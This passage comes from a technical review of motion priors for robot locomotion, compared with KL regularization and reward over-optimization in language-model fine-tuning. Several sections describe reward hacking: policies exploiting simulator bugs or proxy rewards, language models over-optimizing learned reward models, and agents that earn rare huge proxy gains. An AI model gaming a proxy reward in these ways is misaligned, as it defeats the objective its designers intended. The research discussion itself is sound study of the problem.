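The vibrating gait used 13 times as much energy per unit of distance as the AMP gait at the lowest speed and almost five times as much at the highest. The vibrating gait's power use per unit of weight, which is the cost of transport multiplied by speed, rose by only about 40 percent while the speed nearly quadrupled. This suggests that the vibration used most of the power at every speed.

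Hand-written terms removed most of this waste, achieving at least 92 percent of AMP's reduction at every speed. AMP's cost of transport was still 21 to 32 percent lower than the hand-designed reward's. The difference in actual speed probably explains little of this gap, because the cost of transport under the hand-designed reward barely changed between 0.88 and 1.67 meters per second. The hand-designed reward penalized torque rather than power, so a reward with a well-tuned energy term might have come closer to AMP.

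The loss of 0.04 meters per second in tracking accuracy also matters less than it seems, because the vibrating policy achieved its accuracy only in simulation and the team considered it too violent to run on the robot. The AMP policy ran on the real A1, where it followed changing speed and turning commands. It switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 meters per second.

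### How the recordings affect task performance

AMP can reduce task performance much more when the recordings don't suit the task. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to travel in a given direction at target speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second, weighting task and style equally. They trained three policies on each of three sets of recordings. The task return ranges from 0 to 1.

| Recordings | Length | Clips | Task return |
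|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 230 s | 9 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 s | 47 | 0.63 |
| Mixed locomotion | 434 s | 56 | 0.90 |

The policies trained only on walking clips never switched to a run, so they missed the higher target speeds, and those trained only on running clips couldn't match the lower ones. The mixed set was also about twice as long as either of the others, but the amount of data is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because the policies trained on each narrower set failed at the speeds their clips didn't cover.

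The equal weights help explain why the first group of policies kept walking. With an ideal discriminator trained on walking clips, even a run at exactly the right speed earns less total reward than a perfectly imitated walk, unless the walk's task reward falls below 0.25.

An unusual style can also reduce task performance. When the humanoid had to dribble a soccer ball to a target, its task return was 0.78 with the mixed recordings and 0.60 with a single clip of a zombie walk. When it only had to reach a target, the returns were 0.63 and 0.50. With the zombie clip, the return on the direction-and-speed task was 0.94, but the team had fixed the target speed at 1 meter per second for that style, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

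With suitable motion recordings, the loss in task performance can disappear. Peng and colleagues also trained policies without motion data, and AMP performed the tasks about as well as those policies did.

On difficult terrain, a motion prior can even improve task performance. *DAMP* reports an experiment with the Noetix N2, a 1.2-meter humanoid that crosses obstacles without cameras. In training, the terrain became harder whenever the robot covered more than half of the required distance. Removing the motion prior lowered the average difficulty level reached from 5.76 to 4.74 on stairs and from 5.89 to 4.32 on ground with curbs and cobblestones.

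Without the prior, the N2 also tended to move its left and right sides differently. On the hardest terrain, it lifted its legs too high and its ankles collided. These faults occurred even though the reward already penalized energy use and abrupt actions.

### How much weight the style reward needs

Whether a degenerate gait scores better than a natural one depends on how the designer weights task and style. In an invented example, a degenerate gait earns a task reward of 1 and a style reward of 0. A natural gait earns 0.9 for the task and 0.75 for style, which is what a perfect imitator gets from an ideal discriminator. If $\lambda$ is style's share of the total weight, the degenerate gait wins when

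$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 1 \;>\; (1-\lambda)\cdot 0.9 + 0.75\,\lambda$$

which simplifies to

$$\lambda < \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.75} \approx 0.12$$

The degenerate gait scores 0.90 against 0.885 for the alternative when style has 10 percent of the weight, but only 0.50 against 0.825 when style has 50 percent.

The same calculation works for other faults. The threshold is the degenerate gait's advantage in task reward, divided by the sum of that advantage and its disadvantage in style reward.

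| Invented case | Task advantage | Style disadvantage | Style share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, as above | 0.10 | 0.75 | 12% |
| Vibration when the recorded gaits are too slow for the command | 0.50 | 0.75 | 40% |
| Slight limp | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40% |

A mild fault can need a larger style weight than a severe one, because a mildly faulty gait receives almost the same style reward as a natural gait. For example, a weight large enough to remove vibration may not remove a limp.

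The A1 results allow a rough estimate of how much weight the style reward needs on a real system. Computed from average speeds, the forward-speed reward is about 0.98 for the vibrating gait and 0.94 for the AMP gait. If the AMP gait also earned 0.75 for style and the vibrating gait earned nothing, the AMP gait would score higher once style had more than about 5 percent of the weight. Escontrela and colleagues gave it 65 percent. The estimate leaves out turning and moment-to-moment changes in speed, and training might still fail to find the higher-scoring gait.

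### Fixed weights in recent systems

Many systems from 2026 still use fixed weights. Choi and colleagues put 90 percent of the weight on the task reward and 10 percent on an AMP reward trained on 127 clips of human walking. Their task reward already penalized effort and abrupt actions. They tested the motion prior with and without their virtual-slope training, which tilts gravity early in training to encourage an energy-efficient gait. The table gives results for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with forward commands, averaged over three training runs.

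| Training method | Cost of transport | Speed error (m/s) | Episodes without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Virtual slope | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% |
| Motion prior | 0.498 | 0.256 | 15.95% |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.60% |

The motion prior alone reduced the cost of transport by 11.7 percent. The knees' share of the positive work in the main leg joints fell from 30.9 to 17.4 percent, close to the human figure, while the ankles' share doubled to 10.8 percent. The real robot stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally under policies with the prior than under those without it, which made it walk with bent knees.

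Task performance fell substantially. The speed error more than doubled, and the robot failed to make progress in about 16 percent of episodes, although this rate varied widely between training runs. Choi and colleagues attribute the larger errors to slower acceleration toward the commanded speed. Another possible cause is that all the recordings showed walking, while the commands went up to 2 meters per second.

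The energy saving doesn't reflect the worst of these failures, because the team excluded episodes in which the robot traveled less than half a meter. They compared the policies at matched speeds, which matters because those with the motion prior moved more slowly. Adding the virtual slope to the motion prior lowered energy use and the failure rate, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each condition had only three runs.

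The speed error was thus much larger on the G1 with a 10 percent weight on style than on the A1 with a 65 percent weight. The robots, recordings and error measures also differed, so this doesn't mean that a lower style weight increases speed error. It does show that the nominal percentage is a poor guide to how strongly style influences a policy. Choi and colleagues' task reward adds up many terms with their own weights, and doubling all those weights would halve the relative influence of style without changing the 90-to-10 split.

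A motion prior may also make the other reward weights easier to set. *T-GMP* reports that its style reward made training much less sensitive to them, so the team could reuse one set of reward parameters with little adjustment. *DAMP* likewise reports that training was more sensitive and tuning took longer without the motion prior. Neither paper supports this with a systematic test of different weights.

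### Weights that change with the gait or over time

A designer can also give the motion prior a different weight for each gait. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-joint robot consisting of a pair of legs, using

$$r = (1-\beta)\,\alpha\, r^S + \beta\, r^G$$

where $r^S$ is the AMP style reward before scaling and $r^G$ is the task reward.

| Gait | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Multiplier on style | Multiplier on task |
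|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Running and jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Goose-stepping gets the most style reward because the straight-legged kick is the point of the gait. Running and jumping get none.

The reward specifies style more than the multipliers suggest. For every gait, the task reward also includes a term for following a hand-written joint trajectory, and for goose-stepping it adds terms for straight legs and foot kicks. So even without AMP, the running policy trains on a reward that describes how the joints should move.

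The paper's abstract claims that using AMP selectively works better than using it for all five gaits, but the experiments don't include a policy trained with AMP throughout. The main comparison is between the training curves for goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, so the effect of the prior can't be separated from the difference between the gaits. The paper predicts, but doesn't test, that AMP would turn running into something like a fast walk. This is plausible, since Peng and colleagues got that result from walking-only recordings, but they got running from running clips. The problem may therefore lie more in the recordings than in the use of a prior for fast gaits.

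*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* keeps the weight on the style reward fixed but changes what the reward measures. The discriminator for walking and running receives the commanded speed, so the style reward can favor running when that speed is high. The prior therefore doesn't have to be removed for fast gaits, but the method requires suitable recordings of them.

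Another option is to vary the weights during training. *DAMP* lists "dynamic reward interpolation" as part of its method, but its formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and the paper gives no schedule or values for the two weights. Its results therefore provide no evidence on whether varying the weights helps.

A schedule would also have to end at a suitable balance. In the invented vibration example, a designer might start with 50 percent of the weight on style to help the policy find a natural gait, then reduce it to 5 percent to improve speed tracking. With those final weights, the vibrating gait would earn a higher reward than the natural one, so further training could bring it back.

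### Constraints instead of weights

The designer can instead decide how much task performance to give up. Wen, Li and He (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, train a policy to imitate recorded motion as well as possible while keeping its task performance near the best achievable. A constraint of this kind has the form

$$\max_\pi\; S(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\pi) \ge \alpha\, G^*$$

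where $S$ is the style return, $G$ is the task return, $G^*$ is the best achievable task return and $\alpha$ is a fraction just below 1. Training can enforce it by maximizing

$$S(\pi) + \mu\,\big(G(\pi) - \alpha\, G^*\big)$$

and raising the multiplier $\mu$ whenever the task return is too low. This is the technique behind Huang and colleagues' energy budget, except that style is now the objective and the task is the constraint.

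Wen and colleagues designed their method for incomplete or unrealistic recordings, which can lead ordinary methods to improve style at the expense of the task. For example, a humanoid given only walking clips could satisfy the constraint at a target speed of 1 meter per second by walking like the people in the clips. At 5 meters per second, the multiplier would rise until the robot departed from the clips enough to reach that speed. The team reports good task performance and close imitation on several robots.

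The designer still has to choose the fraction $\alpha$. In the vibration example, $G^*$ is 1 and the natural gait has a task return of 0.9, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.85 allows that gait, while setting it to 0.95 rules it out, however good its style.

Simulator errors can also undermine the constraint. For example, a contact bug might let a vibrating robot travel twice as fast as any natural gait. If the task reward is raw speed and the designer estimates $G^*$ from a policy trained on the task alone, natural gaits earn at most half of $G^*$, so a limit of 90 percent would require the robot to exploit the bug. A capped reward for matching a commanded speed reduces this risk.

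Constraints can also replace hand-written style terms. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) describes controllers for six four-legged robots and one biped that needed only three reward coefficients, with constraints replacing much of the usual reward design. Constraints can be easier to choose when they correspond to physical quantities, such as a motor's maximum torque. But a robot can limp without exceeding any torque limit, so physical limits alone don't ensure a natural gait.

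### Comparisons between remedies

Two humanoid studies compare several methods in one setup and find a similar trade-off. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) tests two controllers trained only on hand-written rewards, the same two with AMP added, another adversarial method, and a method that generates reference motions from the speed command. The reward-only controllers tracked speed relatively well but moved the least naturally.

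In *RuN* (2025), a controller trained only on rewards had a slightly lower speed error than a policy that adds corrections to generated motion, but it moved extremely unnaturally. *RuN* measures naturalness partly by Fréchet distance and by errors in joint position and velocity relative to reference motion. These measures favor methods trained on such motion, so they may exaggerate the difference a viewer would see.

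Few studies have directly compared energy penalties with motion priors. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot trained with animal motion had a lower cost of transport than one trained from scratch, although no reward term explicitly targeted energy. The paper says that researchers still need to compare this benefit with that of explicit energy penalties. Choi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since their virtual-slope training includes a temporary penalty on positive power. It saved 3.8 percent by itself, compared with 11.7 percent for the motion prior and 18.7 percent for both. But every condition also kept a permanent effort penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what a motion prior achieves without one.

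No published study appears to compare energy penalties, smoothness penalties, symmetry constraints, restricted action spaces, motion tracking and AMP on the same robot and task. Results from separate papers can't replace such a comparison, because measures with the same name can differ. For example, Escontrela and colleagues count only positive joint power when calculating cost of transport, while Choi and colleagues also count the power absorbed in braking.

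Testing each remedy at a single weight would also be misleading, because a method could look more natural or more accurate only because of the weight its designers chose. A fair comparison would train each method at several weights and measure how much task performance it loses at the same level of naturalness. Liang and colleagues tried several weights for an energy reward, and Huang and colleagues tested nine, but neither study included a motion prior.

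## Motion priors compared with KL regularization toward a reference policy

Fine-tuning a language model raises a problem similar to one in training a simulated walker. The model is rewarded for text that people seem to prefer, and it can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers usually limit this with KL regularization, which penalizes actions that are unlikely under a reference policy. The same penalty can keep a robot close to a controller that already moves naturally, so it is another way to use recorded motion to constrain the gait.

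### The penalty and its optimum

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_0$ in state $s$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

The KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_0$ is zero when the two have identical action probabilities, and large when $\pi$ often chooses actions that $\pi_0$ rarely does. Training maximizes the expected reward minus this divergence multiplied by a weight $\beta$.

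*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of KL regularization for language models. People picked the best of four responses, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on the reward model. The KL penalty kept the language model near its starting point, with $\beta$ either constant or adjusted to hold the divergence at a target value.

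The objective has hardly changed. In the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores the finished response, while the penalty applies to each token (a word or part of a word). The reference policy is most often the model after instruction tuning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training.

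For a single decision, the best policy has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

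The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the last divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for whole trajectories.

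Because of the exponential, a modest change in $\beta$ can determine whether the policy uses an exploit. Suppose the reference policy takes an action once in a million times, and that action earns 10 more reward than any other. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the action's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and takes it about 2 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the policy takes the action 99.8 percent of the time. It takes the action half the time when $\beta$ is about 0.72. Always taking the action incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\log(10^6) = 13.8\,\beta$, which is 13.8 at $\beta = 1$, more than the extra reward of 10, but only 6.9 at $\beta = 0.5$.

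### Reference policies for locomotion

A walking robot makes thousands of decisions in a row. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted the KL penalty at every time step. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(a|x) = \pi_0(a|x)\,\exp\big(Q^*(x,a) - V^*(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the history so far, $Q^*$ is the best achievable future reward after action $a$, net of later KL penalties, and $V^*$ rescales the probabilities. An advantage of 10 can now build up slowly. Suppose one very unlikely action wedges a foot into a contact bug, after which the reference policy's ordinary actions earn an extra 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra return approaches 10, and only the first action incurs a large penalty.

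Tirumala and colleagues learned the reference, which they call a behavior prior, from policies that solve related tasks. They gave it less information than the policy receives. A prior with all of the policy's information could copy the policy, and the penalty would vanish. A prior that can't observe the goal has to represent behavior common to many goals, and one that observes only past actions can represent little more than patterns in the action sequence, such as smoothness. This method can't remove a degenerate gait that all the task policies share, because the prior would learn that gait too.

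Recorded motion avoids this problem. In *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control* (2018), Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues compressed thousands of expert policies into one motor module, a form of learned action space. Policies that used the module for new tasks moved relatively naturally. *Catch & Carry* (2019) describes a simulated humanoid that uses one such module both to move boxes between shelves and to catch and toss balls.

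*Imitate and Repurpose* (Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to real robots, using recordings of dogs for the four-legged ANYmal and of people for the small humanoid OP3. An encoder and decoder learned to imitate the recordings, while a divergence penalty kept the sequence of latent codes close to a simple random process in which each code depends on the one before. When given codes sampled from this process, the trained decoder produces random dog-like or human-like movement. Together, the process and decoder form a policy that could serve as the reference for a KL penalty on a new task.

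For walking, the task policy chose codes for the frozen decoder, and its reward depended only on matching the commanded velocity. ANYmal finished every trial at the tested speeds without falling, in simulation and on hardware. Tracking was worse at very low and high speeds, and the team attributed the problem at high speeds partly to a shortage of fast clips. The real OP3 was less reliable and sometimes unstable. These results support motion-trained controllers, but they don't isolate the effect of a divergence penalty, because the frozen decoder also limits the available movements.

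### Actions compared with state transitions

A KL penalty needs the reference policy's action probabilities, which recordings don't contain, so the designer must first train a controller to reproduce the recordings on the same body with the same action space. AMP needs only the retargeted recordings, because its discriminator compares state transitions. The KL penalty's advantage is that the designer can calculate it directly from the two policies' probabilities, with no discriminator for the trained policy to exploit. The reference policy can still be a poor guide in states it didn't encounter during training, such as the middle of a fall.

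The penalty also depends on how random the reference is. If two policies draw a joint target from normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, the divergence is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Moving a knee target 0.3 radians away from a walking reference therefore adds a penalty of $4.5\,\beta$ per step if $\sigma$ is 0.1 radians, and $18\,\beta$ if $\sigma$ is 0.05. A robot might never learn to run if running requires such changes. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) warns that a KL constraint toward a suboptimal prior can severely restrict a policy in this way, and that the objective gives only limited safety guarantees during training.

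Small changes in action can add up to a large change in state. Suppose a reference policy issues 50 turning-rate commands a second, with an average of zero and independent noise of 0.1 radians per second. After a minute, its heading has typically drifted about 6 degrees. A new policy with the same noise but an average command of 0.01 radians per second has a KL divergence of only 0.005 per step, yet it turns about 34 degrees in the same minute. The penalty over the minute is $15\,\beta$, but at $\beta = 1$ an extra reward of just over 0.005 per step would outweigh it.

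The reverse can happen with vibration. If a policy that acts 30 times a second shifts a joint target by 0.2 radians in alternating directions, the divergence from a reference with $\sigma = 0.1$ is 2 per step for that joint, but a soft joint like the one in the earlier spring calculation would move the leg by only about 0.01 radians. Because the KL penalty applies to the commands, it would strongly discourage the vibration, while an AMP discriminator would have to detect it mostly from the joint velocities.

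KL regularization is also better suited than AMP to a task that needs a rare behavior from a large collection. Suppose the recordings contain ten equally common gaits, and the task needs only one of them. A policy that always picks this gait incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\log 10$, or $2.3\,\beta$, when it picks the gait. There is little further penalty, because the reference would then continue the same gait. Under AMP, the policy gets a style reward of 0.17 instead of 0.75 at every step, by the earlier calculation for mode collapse.

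### Bounded and unbounded penalties

Both methods discourage behavior that is more common under the policy than under the reference, but their penalties grow at very different rates. The table includes the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence, whose penalty grows in proportion to the probability ratio. In practice, each method multiplies its values by its own weight, so only the growth within a column is meaningful. The AMP values assume an ideal discriminator and give the loss relative to a perfect imitator.

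| Policy's probability relative to the reference's | KL penalty | $\chi^2$ penalty | Loss of AMP style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 9 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 999 | 0.75 |
| Reference probability is zero | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.75 |

The style reward is bounded, so a policy can lose at most the style weight per step, and a large enough gain in task reward outweighs that loss. A KL penalty is unbounded, so it could still block such an exploit if $\beta$ were high enough. If the task reward is capped, the bounded style penalty is often sufficient. It also has an advantage when the recordings lack a movement that the robot needs, because a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty for that movement, whereas an unbounded penalty could rule it out.

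AMP's penalty for departing from the recordings is limited because its reward is highest when the discriminator's output reaches the target for real data. Peng and colleagues wrote that AMP's least-squares loss minimizes the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the recorded transitions and the policy's. That would imply an unlimited penalty, but the result they cite doesn't apply to their reward. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) shows that its loss minimizes a $\chi^2$ divergence between the sum of the two distributions and twice the generated one, which requires training the generator toward a discriminator output 1 below the target for real data.

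### Over-optimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its reference while optimizing an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models learned from them. The team then trained language models to score well on a proxy and checked their gold scores. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

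$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. The formula puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. By $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the gold score would be back where it started. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which delays the decline.

Gao and colleagues found that adding an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this could depend on their settings. If the result carries over to robots, a KL penalty would limit how far a policy moves toward an exploit without steering it toward a better gait. Gao and colleagues also note that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

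They suggest collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during optimization. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$. AMP's discriminator also retrains on the policy's latest behavior, and its labels require no human work. But they show only whether a movement came from the recordings, while a new human label can mark an unfamiliar movement as good.

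*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and finds a similar pattern. Correcting for response length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a designer can't use their curve to work out how much more data would make a given KL budget safe.

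### Rare errors with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is almost zero. The paper splits the proxy reward into a true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its true value is no better than the reference policy's.

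As an invented example, suppose errors larger than $t$ occur with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. If a new policy makes errors above 1,000 happen once in a thousand episodes instead of once in a billion, its average proxy reward rises by about 1.5 and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.013. If it instead makes errors above a million happen once in a million episodes, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to about 0.00003. This second policy behaves almost exactly like the reference, and its gain comes from extremely rare, very large errors.

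A contact bug that occasionally flings a robot across the floor could give a raw speed reward a heavy tail. AMP would protect against this no better than a KL penalty. If the bug affected one step in a thousand, the average style reward would fall by at most a thousandth of the style weight. Capping the speed reward prevents this failure under either method, and velocity-tracking rewards are already capped. Kwa and colleagues caution that a cap can also misrepresent the task. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderately large loss to a huge one.

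Tests on two open reward models suggest that heavy tails are not the main problem in current language-model training. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high reward. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

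If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty should keep increasing the true value. Gao and colleagues observed a decline instead. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors were not independent, so responses with large errors also tended to be worse. The same could easily be true of gaits, because the contact forces that produce false speed in a simulator also make a gait violent.

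### Penalizing the state distribution

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed replacing the KL penalty on actions with a $\chi^2$ penalty on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. They assume the proxy and true rewards have correlation $r$ under a base policy. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars have to keep traffic flowing, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

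Let $G$ be the improvement over the base policy in proxy reward and $T$ the improvement in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If $r = 0.8$, $G = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. If the policy does anything the base policy never does, there is no bound. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a comparable guarantee in general.

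The $\chi^2$ penalty also counters the rare jackpots described above. In the example with a KL divergence of 0.013, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 1,000, because the policy has made an event a million times more likely. Kwa and colleagues note that applying a KL penalty to states instead of actions would not have this effect, because the weakness is in the KL divergence itself.

To estimate the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to distinguish the policy's behavior from the base policy's, alternating between training the discriminator and training the policy. This is similar to AMP's training loop, but uses the base policy's experience instead of recordings. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs; values closer to zero are better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

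| Training method | Glucose control | Pandemic control | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states only | −54.7 | −10.68 | −2.18 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

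The glucose result shows how action penalties can fail. The proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on states directly discourages such glucose levels.

The evidence for AMP is more mixed, because its discriminator observes states without actions. In traffic, the $\chi^2$ penalty on states alone did worse than the KL penalty on actions. The table also shows each method at the weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy but seeks policies that do well even if the true reward is an unfavorable one.

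### Where the analogy fails

Laidlaw and colleagues treat a chatbot's single response as one action, which makes penalties on actions and on states equivalent. KL regularization's success there is therefore weak evidence that it would work for a robot, whose small errors accumulate through the physics. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language models too, once training covers long conversations and tool use.

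In language-model training, the reward is learned and the reference policy stays fixed, whereas AMP usually combines a hand-written task reward with a learned discriminator that regularizes the policy. Gao and colleagues' curve describes a policy exploiting a fixed learned reward, so the closest counterpart in locomotion is a policy trained against a frozen discriminator, rather than one that is continually retrained as in AMP.

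A language model's reference policy can also respond sensibly to a much wider range of situations than a controller trained on a few minutes of dog or human motion. A $\beta$ that keeps text fluent could leave a robot unable to step over an obstacle that its recordings never included. None of these over-optimization experiments involved legged robots, so there is no locomotion equivalent of the gold-score curve showing how far a policy can move from its reference before the gait gets worse.

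## Whether motion priors solve reward misspecification or relocate it

Like KL regularization, a motion prior depends on a reference that someone has to choose. A good reference spares the designer from writing down what acceptable movement looks like, but training reproduces any flaws in the reference. Depending on the reference, the same method can therefore look like it solves reward misspecification or like it moves the problem from the reward formula to the data.

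### What recordings supply

Recordings contain details of movement that designers have struggled to write as reward terms. Getting up from the floor is one example. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* compares a G1 humanoid trained with AMP to one trained with HoST, an earlier method that uses no recordings. On flat ground in simulation, both got up in at least 99.7 percent of trials. The HoST robot did so with abrupt, uncoordinated limb movements. The AMP robot folded its legs, pushed up with its arms and raised its trunk, and nobody had to write a reward term for pushing up with the arms. The comparison isn't clean, because the AMP robot's controller also went through two further stages of training.

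A prior may also need very little data. Escontrela and colleagues trained a robot dog with 4.5 seconds of motion data instead of 13 tuned style terms, and it followed commands at speeds that weren't in the clips. They argued that hand-written rewards are often specific to one robot and need a lot of tuning for each new skill. The same recordings can be reused for many tasks, and the trained reward can be too if the prior is frozen, as in SMP.

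Choosing a clip also takes a different kind of judgment from setting 13 weights. Most people can recognize a normal walk, even if they can't specify the joint accelerations that make it normal.

### What the designer still decides

Written out with all its ingredients, the reward is

$$r_t = w^g\, r_t^g + w^s\, r_t^s\big(\phi,\, K,\, T(\mathcal{M})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of clips, $T$ is the retargeting that fits them to the robot, $\phi$ is the list of features that the discriminator receives, and $K$ is the number of time steps in its window. The designer chooses all of these, along with the two weights.

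With an ideal discriminator, the style return is highest when the policy's motion matches the retargeted clips in the chosen features. Errors in the clips or the retargeting become part of that target, and anything the features omit is left out. Better training then brings the policy closer to the wrong target, just as better training on a speed reward produces more effective foot vibration.

Some of these choices involve many smaller ones. In GMR, the retargeting method that *Retargeting Matters* introduces, the user pairs body parts on the human and the robot, and each part has its own scale factor. The method also has two sets of weights for position and orientation errors. Its developers sometimes had to narrow the robot's joint limits to prevent nonhuman movements.

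If every method requires choices, the disagreement comes down to whether the new ones are easier to get right than the old ones.

### How retargeting defects affect policies

*Retargeting Matters* measured the effect of retargeting by keeping the training method fixed. The team converted 21 LAFAN1 recordings for the G1 with three open-source methods, GMR, PHC and ProtoMotions, and also used Unitree's conversion of the same recordings. They then trained a separate BeyondMimic policy on each version without tuning the reward.

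For 14 of the 21 motions, the policies succeeded more than 98 percent of the time whichever method had supplied the reference. Results for the other seven varied widely, and the team traced the worst of them to visible defects:

| Motion and method | Defect | Success in the training simulator | Success in a second simulator | Second simulator, Unitree's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dance, PHC | Body sinks into the floor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
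| Stop-and-go run, ProtoMotions | Legs pass through each other | 20% | 26% | 100% |
| Another dance, GMR | Waist angle jumps suddenly | 96% | 51% | 100% |

PHC's policies failed at two long dances, and in one, the reference sank 60 centimeters into the floor. A trial counted as a success only if the robot's height stayed close to the reference, so a robot that danced well on the floor could still fail. The waist jumps were harder to notice. They affected a ten-second segment, less than 2 percent of the dataset, and the policy mostly handled them until the team changed simulators.

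The team suspected that enough reward engineering and randomization could make up for most retargeting defects. Doing so would put part of the specification back into the reward.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, measured defects more finely. They counted the share of frames in which the robot's pose matched the human's, and in which a foot that should be on the ground was no more than 1 centimeter above or below it and slid no faster than 10 centimeters a second. The retargeting method SINK reshapes a model of the human body to the robot's proportions before matching poses, and PhySINK adds penalties for joint-limit violations, poor ground contact and sliding. The researchers also trained policies on AMASS recordings retargeted by each method and tested them on about 7,500 held-out clips.

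| Retargeting method | Pose matches | No floating | No penetration | No sliding | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse kinematics | 27.6% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| GMR | 56.3% | 14.7% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
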